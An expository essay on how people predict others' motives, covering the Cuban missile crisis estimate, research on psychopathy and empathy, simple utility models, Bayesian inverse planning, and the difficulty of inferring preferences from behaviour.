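An appeal to loyalty assumes that a person has friends, a family or a cause he doesn't want to betray. An appeal to shame assumes that he wants to think well of himself, or wants somebody else to think well of him. Either may fail with a person who has psychopathy. Most hostile people have these motives, but they may not have them towards the person making the appeal. A gang member may feel no shame about robbing a stranger but a great deal about giving his friends' names to the police. To predict what he will do, the police need to know whose opinion matters to him.

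An appeal to shame also fails when the person doesn't recognise himself in the accusation. In a study that Bond and DePaulo cite, college students rated 555 words for personality traits and put "liar" at the bottom. People still lie, partly because they rarely think of their own falsehoods as lies, so a man asked whether he is ashamed to be a liar may sincerely say no.

The wish to avoid humiliation affects governments too. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its nuclear weapons from the island. Galinsky and colleagues point out that this allowed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to announce that he had saved Cuba. They credit the proposal to Tommy Thompson, an adviser who knew Khrushchev well and understood that he needed to save face. Kennedy also secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from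 Turkey, which gave Khrushchev another reason to accept. But Thompson had correctly identified something Khrushchev wanted, although American intelligence analysts had failed to predict Khrushchev's behavior a month earlier.

### The missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union sharply increased its shipments of military supplies to Cuba. On 19 September, the United States Intelligence Board approved a formal estimate of what the Soviets were doing. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that drafted such estimates, quotes and defends its conclusions in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964).

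The analysts judged that the Soviet Union valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was sending arms to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They considered whether the Soviets might also install nuclear missiles or build a submarine base, either of which would bring a considerable military advantage. They thought both unlikely because either would break with past Soviet practice and require a much greater willingness to take risks. On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba.

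Kent argues that the analysts had almost no evidence to work from. The CIA's inspector general later searched the reports from observers in Cuba and found eight that might have referred to the missiles. Kent thought at most three deserved serious attention, and none of the three had arrived in time. Keeley (2022), in *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, dates the first credible report to 21 September, two days after the estimate.

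Without direct evidence, the analysts reasoned from what they took to be Soviet intentions. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises. Americans were furious about having a communist government so close to them, and the analysts assumed that Moscow knew this. They concluded that the Soviet leaders would not take such a large risk, especially in Cuba.

Kent also says that analysts generally assume a foreign leader is sane and well informed, has to discuss his decisions with advisers, and understands his country's traditional interests. Kent thinks such a leader is not very difficult to predict. In his view, the analysts failed because Khrushchev did something foolish: "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

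Some critics told Kent that he should have looked at the world through Soviet eyes. He found this advice unhelpful because his Soviet experts had spent their careers doing that. He also doubted that role-playing the Soviet leadership would have helped. Another intelligence service had once set up a group, including former Communists, to imitate the Kremlin. The group produced perfect Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, but Kent thought Khrushchev would have ignored them. Its members had learned to simulate a generic Communist rather than the particular Communists who governed the Soviet Union.

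Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, is not convinced by Kent's defence. He thinks the analysts imagined "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American opinion as well as they did. Intelligence analysts call this form of projection mirror-imaging, and it is most tempting when they know least. Richards Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, collected articles he had written for the CIA on mental errors of this kind. In the chapter *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, he tells analysts not to fill gaps in their knowledge by assuming that another government will do what the American government, or other Americans, would do in its place.

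The analysts had, however, identified Khrushchev's main goal correctly. Smith, relying on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, writes that Khrushchev was very worried that the United States would invade Cuba, and that the wider military value of the missiles seems to have been a secondary motive. But the analysts misjudged his beliefs. They thought that missiles would provoke an attack, while Khrushchev expected that missiles, once ready to fire, would prevent one. Kent admits that the analysts did not consider that the Soviets might see missiles as a stronger deterrent. Like many people in the violin experiment, they wrongly assumed that someone else saw the situation as they did.

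Kent made a similar error when he later tried to explain the decision. He suggested that Khrushchev had thought American resolve was weakening after the United States accepted setbacks in Cuba, Berlin and Laos. But according to Smith, Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive. Kent's explanation was plausible and relied on ordinary motives, but it seems to have been wrong.

CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* counts the estimate among the greatest blunders in the history of American intelligence. This may be a little harsh. Events that analysts reasonably judge unlikely sometimes happen, and CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* points out that critics who already know the outcome tend to exaggerate how well they would have done. But John McCone, the director of the CIA, had argued in August that the Soviets would take the risk.

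Smith's more useful criticism is that the analysts never examined their assumption that Moscow understood how angry Americans were. If they had stated it, policymakers could have questioned it, and might even have told the Soviets plainly how the United States would react. Kent wanted a single clear judgement because he thought a list of everything the Soviets might do was no use to anyone who had to plan. The analysts could have given that judgement and still stated the assumption it depended on.

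### Mistakes about enemies' motives

The analysts gave the Soviet leaders credit for being sensible. People in a bitter conflict more often make the opposite mistake and think their enemies' motives are worse than they are. Waytz, Young and Ginges reported in 2014 that Democrats and Republicans in the United States, and Israelis and Palestinians, tended to attribute their own side's part in the conflict to love of their own group and the other side's part to hatred. The researchers call this the motive attribution asymmetry. The two sides' accounts contradict each other, so they can't both be right, but the asymmetry doesn't show what either side's motives really are, since people may flatter their own side as much as they malign the other.

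This affects what people expect an enemy to do. An enemy who fights to protect his own people might accept a settlement that keeps them safe, whereas an enemy who fights out of hatred might not. In one of the experiments, Israelis who attributed hatred to the other side were more pessimistic about resolving the conflict. In another, the asymmetry shrank when the researchers offered Democrats and Republicans money for judging the other party's motives accurately. Apparently they could judge their opponents more accurately but did not usually make the effort.

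In 1997 the psychologist Roy Baumeister described an extreme version of the same mistake, which he called the myth of pure evil. People who accept the myth imagine that wrongdoers harm innocent victims for pleasure. Baumeister argued that this is rarely true, and that most wrongdoers want money or power, are avenging an insult, or believe they are serving a good cause. He also observed that a victim usually loses far more than the wrongdoer gains. A thief may break a car window worth hundreds of pounds to steal a coat that he sells for ten. The owner sees the damage and looks for a motive to match it, such as spite, when the thief only wanted money.

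Decent people also find it hard to imagine doing terrible things. The philosopher Adam Morton argued that most people have barriers that stop them from even considering certain ways of harming others. A woman who imagines being a mugger may understand that he needs money and see that an old man with a wallet is walking towards him, but find that she can't choose to hit the old man. She may then conclude that the mugger has a monstrous desire that she lacks. On Morton's account, he is more likely to have learned a way around the barrier, for instance by telling himself that the victim deserves it.

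Most hostile people want much the same things as everyone else, and differ mainly in whom they are willing to harm to get them. To predict what such a person will do, an observer only has to simulate someone with ordinary motives but no reluctance to hurt strangers. The prediction would be wrong for the few people who enjoy cruelty.

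## Predicting people with psychopathy

Psychologists use the word psychopathy for a cluster of personality traits that includes low empathy, impulsiveness and a readiness to manipulate and exploit people. The popular picture of a psychopath is roughly someone with ordinary motives who doesn't mind hurting strangers. If that picture is accurate, a person with psychopathy wants most of what other people want but lacks the reluctance to hurt strangers that we usually assume when predicting what someone will do.

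### Definition and measurement

The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley popularised the idea of psychopathy in his 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity*. According to The Marshall Project (2025), he was frustrated until his death in 1984 that most researchers either doubted the idea or could not agree on a definition. In 1991 the psychologist Robert Hare published the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which is now the usual measure in prisons and courts.

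An assessor interviews the person, reads his records and gives him 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes four groups of items. Interpersonal items include manipulation and pathological lying, affective items include callousness and shallow emotions, lifestyle items include impulsiveness, and antisocial items cover crime and poor control of behaviour. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 25 or 30 points out of 40, but the traits vary by degree and the threshold is a convention. Estimates of the prevalence of psychopathy range from about 1 to 4.5 per cent among adults and from 10 to 35 per cent among prisoners.

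Antisocial personality disorder is a broader diagnosis than psychopathy, based mainly on a long record of breaking rules and violating other people's rights. *Kan psykopati behandles* (2012), a Norwegian article on whether psychopathy is treatable, reports that 50 to 80 per cent of prisoners meet the criteria for the disorder, compared with 15 to 25 per cent for psychopathy. On these figures, at least half of the prisoners with the disorder do not have psychopathy. This matters for prediction because a man may steal for years and feel guilty every time. A diagnosis of psychopathy is supposed to reveal something about his motives, beyond what his record shows he is willing to do. A meta-analysis, *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (2022), also found that psychopathy and antisocial behaviour are associated with different patterns of empathy.

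On the standard picture, people with psychopathy want money, status, pleasure and freedom, and they know which acts others condemn. They have less affective empathy and guilt than most people, and threats affect them less. Some parts of this picture have stronger evidence than others.

### Reading other people's minds

Early studies suggested that people with psychopathy have no trouble understanding others. Blair and colleagues (1996) asked 25 offenders with psychopathy and a comparison group of 25 to interpret stories. Richell and colleagues (2003) showed photographs of people's eyes to 19 men with psychopathy and 18 without, who had to choose the word that best described each person's state of mind. Neither study found a deficit.

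Song and colleagues combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with stronger psychopathic traits did slightly worse on theory-of-mind tasks. The correlation was −0.126, so the traits account for less than 2 per cent of the variation in performance. The corresponding correlation for schizophrenia is about 0.5 in size. Song and colleagues calculate that a study would need about 388 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect they found, so small studies could easily miss it. In samples from prisons, forensic units and psychiatric institutions alone, the result was compatible with no effect.

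A more recent study, *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, points the other way. Gillespie and Abu-Akel showed 92 healthy adults a film about four friends having dinner and asked them what the characters were thinking and feeling. Participants who scored higher on meanness, which includes callousness and lack of remorse, made fewer mistakes, and in particular were less likely to read too much into what the characters did. The participants were mostly young women and scored higher for psychopathic traits than several other community samples, so the result needs to be replicated before it counts for much against the meta-analysis.

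Most of these tests measure how well people can think about another mind when asked to. *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers, 2018) tested whether 106 male offenders did so without being asked. Each man saw pictures of a figure in a room with dots on the walls. In some pictures, some of the dots were behind the figure, so it could see fewer than he could. He had to report either how many dots he saw or how many the figure saw. People are usually slower to report their own number when the figure's number is different, which suggests that they have worked out what the figure sees even though they don't need to.

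This delay was smaller in men with higher psychopathy scores. But when they had to report what the figure saw, their own view slowed them as much as it slowed the other men. Men who were slowed less by the figure's view also tended to have more assault charges. However, a figure facing one wall may simply draw attention to that wall, as an arrow would, so the men with high scores may have been better at ignoring a distraction rather than less inclined to consider another mind.

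If Drayton and colleagues are right, the men can take another person's perspective but don't do it by habit. *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems, interprets their result to mean that people with psychopathy consider another person's perspective when it helps them and ignore it when it doesn't. A predictor should then expect uneven behaviour. A man who wants a loan from his sister may know which childhood memory to mention, then fail to notice a week later that he has ruined her birthday. She might wrongly conclude from the ruined birthday that he is too oblivious to have manipulated her into giving him the loan.

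### Sharing and caring about feelings

*The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a review, describes a study by Lockwood and colleagues that measured cognitive and affective empathy in 110 adults from the general public. Those with stronger psychopathic traits shared other people's feelings less but were no worse at taking their perspective. Those with stronger autistic traits showed the opposite pattern. The study is useful because it measured both kinds of empathy in the same people and found that one could be lower without the other, although few of these adults would have been close to the threshold for psychopathy.

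Sharing a feeling is also different from caring about it. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, researchers asked boys how much they would mind the consequences of an aggressive act, including the victim's feelings. Compared with other boys, those with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less, especially when the aggression was a deliberate way to get something. This finding comes closest to what a predictor needs to know, but it relies on the boys' own reports.

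It is less clear whether adults with psychopathy are unable to share other people's feelings or just don't do so spontaneously. Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people while they watched videos of emotional interactions between hands. The offenders showed less activity in brain regions that are active when people have such experiences themselves. The difference shrank when the researchers told the participants to empathise with the people in the videos, as *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* also reports.

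Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, got a less encouraging result with a larger sample of 121 prisoners. They concluded that imagining another person in pain did not evoke empathy in those with high psychopathy scores. The two studies used different instructions and scenes, and both relied on brain activity, which is only indirect evidence of what someone feels. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that most earlier studies had only recorded participants' responses to pictures. Such studies can show that people with psychopathy respond less, but not that they cannot respond.

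Whether people with psychopathy can empathize when told to could be the most important question for therapy. It matters less for prediction, because a man who is about to cheat his business partner isn't being told to empathize with her.

### Knowledge of right and wrong

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) argues that people with psychopathy know what others consider wrong. If they didn't, a predictor simulating them would have to adjust for different beliefs as well as different motives. The study compared 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. Each man read 21 moral dilemmas and said, yes or no, whether he would carry out the action described. In some, he could save several people by an impersonal act, such as flipping a switch that diverts a runaway trolley towards one person. In others, he would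 have to harm someone directly, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

All three groups said yes more often to the impersonal acts, and they did not differ reliably in how often they said yes. However, 14 people are too few to show that a group is normal. In eight of the 11 dilemmas where a man had to harm one person directly to help others, the offenders with psychopathy said yes more often on average than the comparison groups, though Cima and colleagues attribute this to chance. Asking "Would you do it?" also mixes a man's moral views with his prediction of what he would do.

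Larger bodies of evidence mostly suggest that the deficit is small. Larsen, a philosopher who doubts much of the standard picture, cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies with 4,376 participants that found only subtle differences in moral judgement. The differences may be larger for some kinds of harm. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without any feeling for the victim. When its researchers asked separately about causing emotional distress, psychopathic traits did affect people's judgements.

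People with psychopathy may also know the rules without accepting them. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which some participants judged whether an act was acceptable to them personally, while others judged whether society would accept it. The results suggested that psychopathic traits affect a person's own standards and, to some extent, their understanding of society's. A predictor can therefore assume that a man with psychopathy knows that fraud is wrong, but may want to check whether he realises how much a remark will frighten someone.

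### Changing one weight

A simple model shows that a predictor would have to change very little if the standard picture were right. Suppose an agent values an outcome at x + wy, where x is what he gets, y is what another person gets, and w is how much he cares about that person. He can cheat his business partner (option A), which gives him 10 and her −20, or deal with her honestly (option B), which gives him 6 and her 0.

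If w is 0.5, A is worth 10 − 10 = 0 to him and B is worth 6, so he deals honestly. If w is 0, A is worth 10 and B is still worth 6, so he cheats. He is indifferent at w = 0.2, where both are worth 6. A penalty of 5 for cheating reduces the value of A to 5 for the man who doesn't care about his partner, so he deals honestly too.

The predictor has changed only one number. She still assumes that he prefers 10 to 6, dislikes penalties and can work out which option pays better. She can also see that telling him how much his partner will suffer is useless, because it changes only y, which he multiplies by zero. Telling him that his partner keeps copies of the accounts may change his mind.

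The model may need a second correction, because people with psychopathy seem to respond less to threats and punishments. In a standard stress test, Cima and colleagues found that cortisol, a stress hormone, rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the offenders with psychopathy. In 2004, Blair and colleagues tested learning from punishment. Participants saw eight numbers repeatedly and had to learn that responding to four of them earned points and responding to the other four lost points. People with psychopathy learned to respond to the winning numbers as well as other people did, but they kept responding to the losing ones more often. Other people made fewer of these mistakes when the losses were larger, but those with psychopathy did not.

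If the man in the example feels a penalty of 5 as only 2.5, cheating is worth 7.5 to him and he cheats. A penalty above 8 would deter him, because he would feel it as more than 4. The experiment tested whether people learn from losses they have already suffered. It suggests that one bad experience may not stop him from trying again, but it doesn't show that he discounts penalties in this way. He may respond normally to a penalty explained to him in advance.

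His weight, w, could also be negative. Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Different patterns of connectivity between brain regions involved in empathic arousal* (2025) describes a study in which highly psychopathic offenders showed increased activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in reward, when they imagined other people in pain. The researchers thought some of them might find others' pain rewarding. The region is also active in other goal-directed processing, so this is weak evidence of pleasure. But if w were −0.2, his partner's loss of 20 would add 4 to the value of cheating, and a penalty of 5 would not be enough.

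| The agent | Value of cheating | Value of honesty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about his partner (w = 0.5) | 0 | 6 | Honesty |
| Doesn't care (w = 0) | 10 | 6 | Cheating |
| Doesn't care, penalty of 5 | 5 | 6 | Honesty |
| Doesn't care, feels half the penalty | 7.5 | 6 | Cheating |
| Enjoys her loss (w = −0.2), penalty of 5 | 9 | 6 | Cheating |

All of these agents fit the same model with different numbers, but an agent with an alien motive does not. Suppose that an agent turns down both A and B for a third option, C, which gives nothing to the agent or the other person. B is better than C by 6 whatever the value of w, so neither indifference nor spite can explain the choice. If C produces a thousand paperclips and the agent wants paperclips, the choice makes sense, but the predictor has to add a term for paperclips to the model. She can't discover by adjusting w that the term is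 missing, or what it should count.

If the paperclip agent cheats someone to buy wire, its behaviour fits w = 0, and the predictor may mistake it for a psychopath. In *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?*, Cooperman (2026) compares misbehaving AI systems to psychopaths, but admits that the comparison is forced.

### Why victims are still deceived

A man with psychopathy can deceive people even if changing one weight is enough to predict him, because his victims usually don't know that they need to change it. Even on the highest estimate, more than 95 per cent of adults do not have psychopathy, so it is normally sensible to assume that a new acquaintance has some concern for others.

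His behaviour may not correct the assumption for a long time. Suppose that sharing a client with his partner gives him 8 and her 5, while working alone gives him 6 and her nothing. He will share the client whether w is 0.5 or 0. She could work with him happily for years and learn nothing about w until their interests conflicted. He may also make small sacrifices to win her trust before a larger fraud. She will probably take these for kindness, since kindness is why she would make them.

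Simulation makes the mistake worse. When the partner asks herself whether he would empty the company's account, she imagines doing it to a friend, feels guilty and concludes that he wouldn't. She knows that he likes money and may even know that he could get away with it, but she has projected her own guilt onto him. If she catches him and he apologises, she may assume that remorse will stop him from doing it again, because it would stop her.

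A man with psychopathy has the opposite task when he predicts a woman without it, because he has to add guilt, a motive he hardly feels. This need not be difficult, since he has spent his life among people who feel guilty and can learn that they keep promises, dislike accusing a friend and often forgive someone who cries. Drayton and colleagues' results suggest that he can take her perspective when he tries. So a person can understand how a motive works without having much of it, at least after years of observing it in others.

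### Doubts about the diagnosis

This account assumes that people who meet the criteria for psychopathy lack empathy and guilt, which some researchers doubt. Larsen, McLaren and colleagues (2025) reviewed 66 studies of empathy in 5,711 people, most of them offenders, assessed with Hare's checklists. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* reports that only 11 per cent of the studies' 1,672 results were statistically significant. Larsen and colleagues concluded there was little evidence that people with high scores differ in empathy.

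Counting significant results is a crude method, because small studies usually miss small effects. Song and colleagues estimate that the typical study in their meta-analysis had only about a 22 per cent chance of detecting the effect they found. If studies of empathy had the same chance, most results would miss a real difference. But in Larsen and colleagues' review, studies with greater statistical power found a smaller share of significant results than weaker studies did. If there were a real effect, one would expect them to find a larger share.

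A better reply is that the studies may not have measured whether people are moved by others' emotions. Many tested whether people could recognise emotions in faces, and a man may recognise fear well without being moved by it. Others asked people to describe their own empathy in questionnaires, and a habitual liar has good reason to describe himself as kind. But the checklist is open to a similar objection. Assessors have to judge from interviews and records whether a man feels remorse, and Larsen and colleagues note that clinicians find such traits hard to score reliably.

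The checklist also puts very different people in the same category. Only four of its 20 items make up the affective group, which covers callousness, shallow emotions, lack of remorse and failure to accept responsibility. A man could score zero on all four and still reach 32 points, above the stricter threshold, if he scored the maximum on everything else. A high total therefore doesn't guarantee a lack of guilt, although such a case would be rare because the traits tend to occur together. People in the category also differ in how well they plan. *Executive functions in psychopathy*, another meta-analysis, found slightly poorer planning and self-control in people with psychopathic traits, but only the impulsive and antisocial traits accounted for the difference. A predictor who knows only that a man has psychopathy can't tell whether to expect a patient fraudster or someone who steals a car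 on impulse.

Larsen and colleagues also question whether people with psychopathy are as dangerous as their reputation suggests. Larsen's *False-Positives in Psychopathy Assessment* cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Yang and colleagues that found no significant relationship between psychopathic personality traits and violence. The checklist does predict crime in general moderately well, but critics consider this trivial. Past crimes add to a person's score, and people who have committed crimes are more likely to commit others.

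Gillespie and Abu-Akel cite stronger evidence of danger, a review covering about 77,000 people in which psychopathic traits correlated with dangerousness at 0.284. If half of a group had high scores and half of the group later did something dangerous, a correlation of that size would mean about 64 per cent of the high scorers did so, compared with 36 per cent of the low scorers. That difference is large enough to matter to a prison service deciding where to concentrate its staff. It is much less helpful for predicting what one man will do, because more than a third of the high scorers would do nothing dangerous. A better guide would be how he has treated people who could neither reward nor punish him.

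## Inferring an unfamiliar goal from behaviour

A predictor who doesn't share an agent's values can sometimes learn them by watching what the agent does. Children begin to do this in their second year. In *Early Reasoning About Desires*, Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) gave toddlers a bowl of small crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli. Nearly all preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods in front of them. She showed half of the children that she loved the crackers and found the broccoli disgusting, and showed the other half the opposite. Then she held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked for some.

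Most of the 14-month-olds and 30 per cent of the 18-month-olds gave the experimenter nothing. Among the 18-month-olds who gave her something, 76 per cent gave her the food she liked when she shared the usual taste for crackers, and 69 per cent did so when she preferred broccoli, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 14-month-olds who responded tended to give her crackers either way, as did seven of the eight who responded when she preferred broccoli. The younger half of the 18-month-olds did no better than chance when she wanted broccoli, so the ability to act on a taste unlike their own may appear at around that age.

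The older children may just have wanted to make the experimenter smile again. Repacholi and Gopnik doubt this, because the children laughed at the disgusted face and seemed intrigued by it. But the task was fairly easy, because a liking for broccoli is an ordinary human motive with an unusual object, and the experimenter expressed it with a smile, which the children already understood. An agent with an alien motive may give no such sign, and then an observer has to rely on its choices.

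### Inverse planning

Choices can reveal preferences. If a woman takes five red sweets from a jar of mostly blue ones, she probably likes red. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites evidence that preschool children make this kind of inference. In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) found that a simple model of choice from economics could explain children's inferences in several experiments, including how they learn that someone's tastes differ from their own.

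Inverse planning applies the same reasoning to a series of actions. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum gave it a mathematical form in 2009. The observer starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each. She works out how likely the agent would be to act as it did if it had each goal, and then applies Bayes's rule:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) / P(actions)

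P(actions) is the sum of the numerators for all the goals on her list, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

She also needs a rule for how likely an agent is to take an action, given its goal. A common choice assumes that the agent usually does what is best for its goal but sometimes slips:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

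The number β measures how consistently the agent chooses better actions over worse ones. If β is 0, the agent acts at random, and when β is large, the agent almost always takes the best action. Researchers call such an agent noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

A related theory, the naive utility calculus of Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, holds that people inferring what someone wants also consider the effort or discomfort an action involves. A man who wades through an icy stream to pick an apple, when he could have had a pear without getting wet, must like apples much more than pears. An observer would have learned less if he had picked an apple hanging in front of him.

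Suppose a guard is watching an intruder on a screen. At each junction in the building, the left corridor leads towards a safe and the right one towards the computer room. She thinks he wants either money or computers, and considers these equally likely. If he wants money, a left turn is worth 1 to him and a right turn 0. If he wants computers, the values are reversed. She takes β to be 2.

If he wants money, the probability that he turns left is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39/8.39 ≈ 0.88. If he wants computers, it is 0.12. Because the two goals were equally likely at the start, the probability that he wants money is 0.88 after one left turn. Each left turn multiplies the odds that he wants money by e², or about 7.4, so a second one raises the probability to 0.98.

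An observer can weigh an agent's possible beliefs as well as its possible goals. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Suppose that, before he picks up the can, the chance that he wants anchovies is 2 per cent and the chance that he wants tuna is 98 per cent, and that someone who wants tuna picks up anchovies by mistake 5 per cent of the time. The anchovy explanation then has a weight of 0.02 and the tuna explanation a weight of 0.049, so the chance that he wants tuna is still 71 per cent. An observer who knew nothing about his tastes would have concluded that he liked anchovies.

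### A goal that is not on the list

Now suppose the intruder is the paperclip agent, and the stationery cupboard is next to the safe. The agent turns left twice, and the guard becomes 98 per cent sure that it wants money. She has applied Bayes's rule correctly, but the rule only divides probability among the goals she has thought of.

Adding "something else" to her list wouldn't help the guard here. Suppose she gives it a probability of 10 per cent and assumes that an agent with some other goal is equally likely to turn left or right. After two left turns, the probability of "something else" falls to under 7 per cent, because money explains the turns better. It would rise only if the agent did things that made little sense for either money or computers. If the agent alternated between left and right, for example, "something else" would reach 60 per cent after six turns. The guard would then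 know that she had missed something, but she would still have to think of paperclips herself.

Once an observer has identified one goal, she can often work out others. De Font-Reaulx points out that if Miriam gets a flu vaccination, we can infer that she doesn't want flu. He is also confident that one of Emmanuel Macron's cousins, whom he has never met, wouldn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, since it would threaten things the man surely cares about, such as his health. By the same reasoning, we can infer that an agent that wants paperclips also wants wire. But this reasoning has to start from a known goal or value, and in the scorpion case it starts from one that nearly all humans share.

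### Mistakes about how the agent chooses

The guard may have the right goals on her list and still be wrong about how the intruder chooses. Some of these errors do little harm. If his real β is 1, two left turns should make her 88 per cent confident that he wants money. She is 98 per cent confident instead, but her guess is still more likely to be right than wrong.

A systematic error is worse than a random one. Suppose he wants computers but misremembers the building's plan and thinks the computer room is on the left. The guard assumes that wrong turns are rare, independent slips, so each one makes her prediction worse, and after three she is more than 99 per cent sure that he wants money.

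This is a practical problem for AI researchers who want a system to learn what people value by observing them, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites 2015 work by Owain Evans and colleagues showing that the assumption of noisy rationality can fail in this way. People procrastinate and give in to temptation in regular patterns, and a system that treats each lapse as random will eventually infer that they wanted to lapse. Evans and colleagues instead inferred biases and preferences together. They included particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, among the possible explanations of a person's behaviour. This should work if the person's real bias is one of those included.

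It would be better to learn from an agent's behaviour how it chooses, without guessing its biases in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this is impossible without further assumptions.

### Planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a planner and a reward. The reward represents the agent's goal as a number for each action in each situation. The planner is how the agent chooses, including its biases and mistakes. Together they produce a policy, a rule for what the agent does in every situation. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer the planner and the reward from it.

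An observer who knows an agent's whole policy can predict perfectly what it will do in any situation, so further observation would add nothing. Even then, any reward is compatible with what she knows, because for every reward there is a planner that turns it into the observed policy. One such planner produces that policy whatever the reward is.

Take a woman who drinks six cups of coffee a day and sleeps badly. Most people would say that she wants to sleep well and has a weakness for caffeine. But her behaviour fits other descriptions equally well:

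- She is perfectly rational, and everything she does, including drinking the sixth cup, is exactly what she wants.
- She is perfectly anti-rational. She hates everything she does and always picks the option she hates most.
- She wants nothing, and acts from fixed habits that would be the same whatever she wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't rule out these contrived descriptions. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Any planner and reward that fit the woman's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so their program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The contrived explanations need programs only slightly longer than that. For example, the perfectly rational one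 adds only an instruction to score whatever she does as 1 and everything else as 0, and another to choose the highest score.

The ordinary explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. Human biases are complicated. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. So someone who always preferred the simplest explanation would tend to choose a contrived one.

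Simplicity can't even distinguish a reward from its opposite. Suppose the woman wants to sleep badly, but her planner reverses every wish before acting on it. She will behave exactly like someone who wants to sleep well but has the usual weakness for coffee, and the program that models her needs only two extra minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the contrived explanations are among the simplest, provided the programming language is reasonable, but their case that the ordinary explanation is more complex is mostly informal. The NeurIPS reviews of a draft, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), record similar reservations. One reviewer thought that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the basic impossibility result in 2017, and that the new argument about simplicity relied on a strong assumption. After reading the authors' reply,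 the reviewer found the assumption convincing.

### Alice's poker hand

Perfectly anti-rational people seem implausible, so Armstrong also describes a more realistic case, which he credits to Xavier O'Rourke. In *Poker example*, Alice is playing the last round of a hand against Bob. She has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has raised, and she must either call (match his bet and compare cards) or fold and let him win.

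Alice may want to win money, or she may be more interested in taking Bob home and think that he will be in a better mood if he beats her. She may believe that Bob is very unlikely to have the winning pair, or she may take his confident play as a sign that he probably has it.

| | Thinks Bob has the weaker hand | Thinks Bob has the winning pair |
|---|---|---|
| Wants money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants Bob | Folds | Calls |

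Suppose an observer considers all four combinations of belief and desire equally likely, and Alice calls. Two combinations remain, and Alice wants money in one and Bob in the other. The observer has learned which belief would accompany each desire, but the probability that she wants money is still one half.

The observer could ask Alice, but people are often dishonest about both poker and sexual attraction. Watching other hands might not help either. If Alice is attracted to Bob, she may have played hard all evening because she thinks he will enjoy beating a strong opponent.

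These answers show that the observer might fail, though in practice she would probably find out fairly soon. Armstrong largely accepts this in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. An Alice who wants money and an Alice who wants Bob would respond differently to Bob's flirting, confide different things to their friends, and react differently to a glimpse of his cards. But Armstrong argues that we can interpret these differences only because we already assume a great deal about how people behave. An agent could want Bob and yet act in every situation exactly as a money-loving Alice would, but we ignore this possibility because no human is like that.

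### Shared assumptions and the principle of charity

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to human observers as well as to machines, yet people routinely judge one another's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable choice. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people can't have learned them from observation alone. Simulating another agent supplies one such assumption, because a predictor who uses her own decision-making has already chosen a planner.

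In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong suggests that people hold these assumptions as fragments, such as "he's being silly" or the common view that drink makes people less rational. Regret is especially useful to an observer. If the coffee drinker lies awake wishing she had stopped at two cups, most people would take this as evidence that the other four were a mistake. The inference is sensible, but it assumes that her regret shows what she really wants and that drinking the extra cups doesn't.

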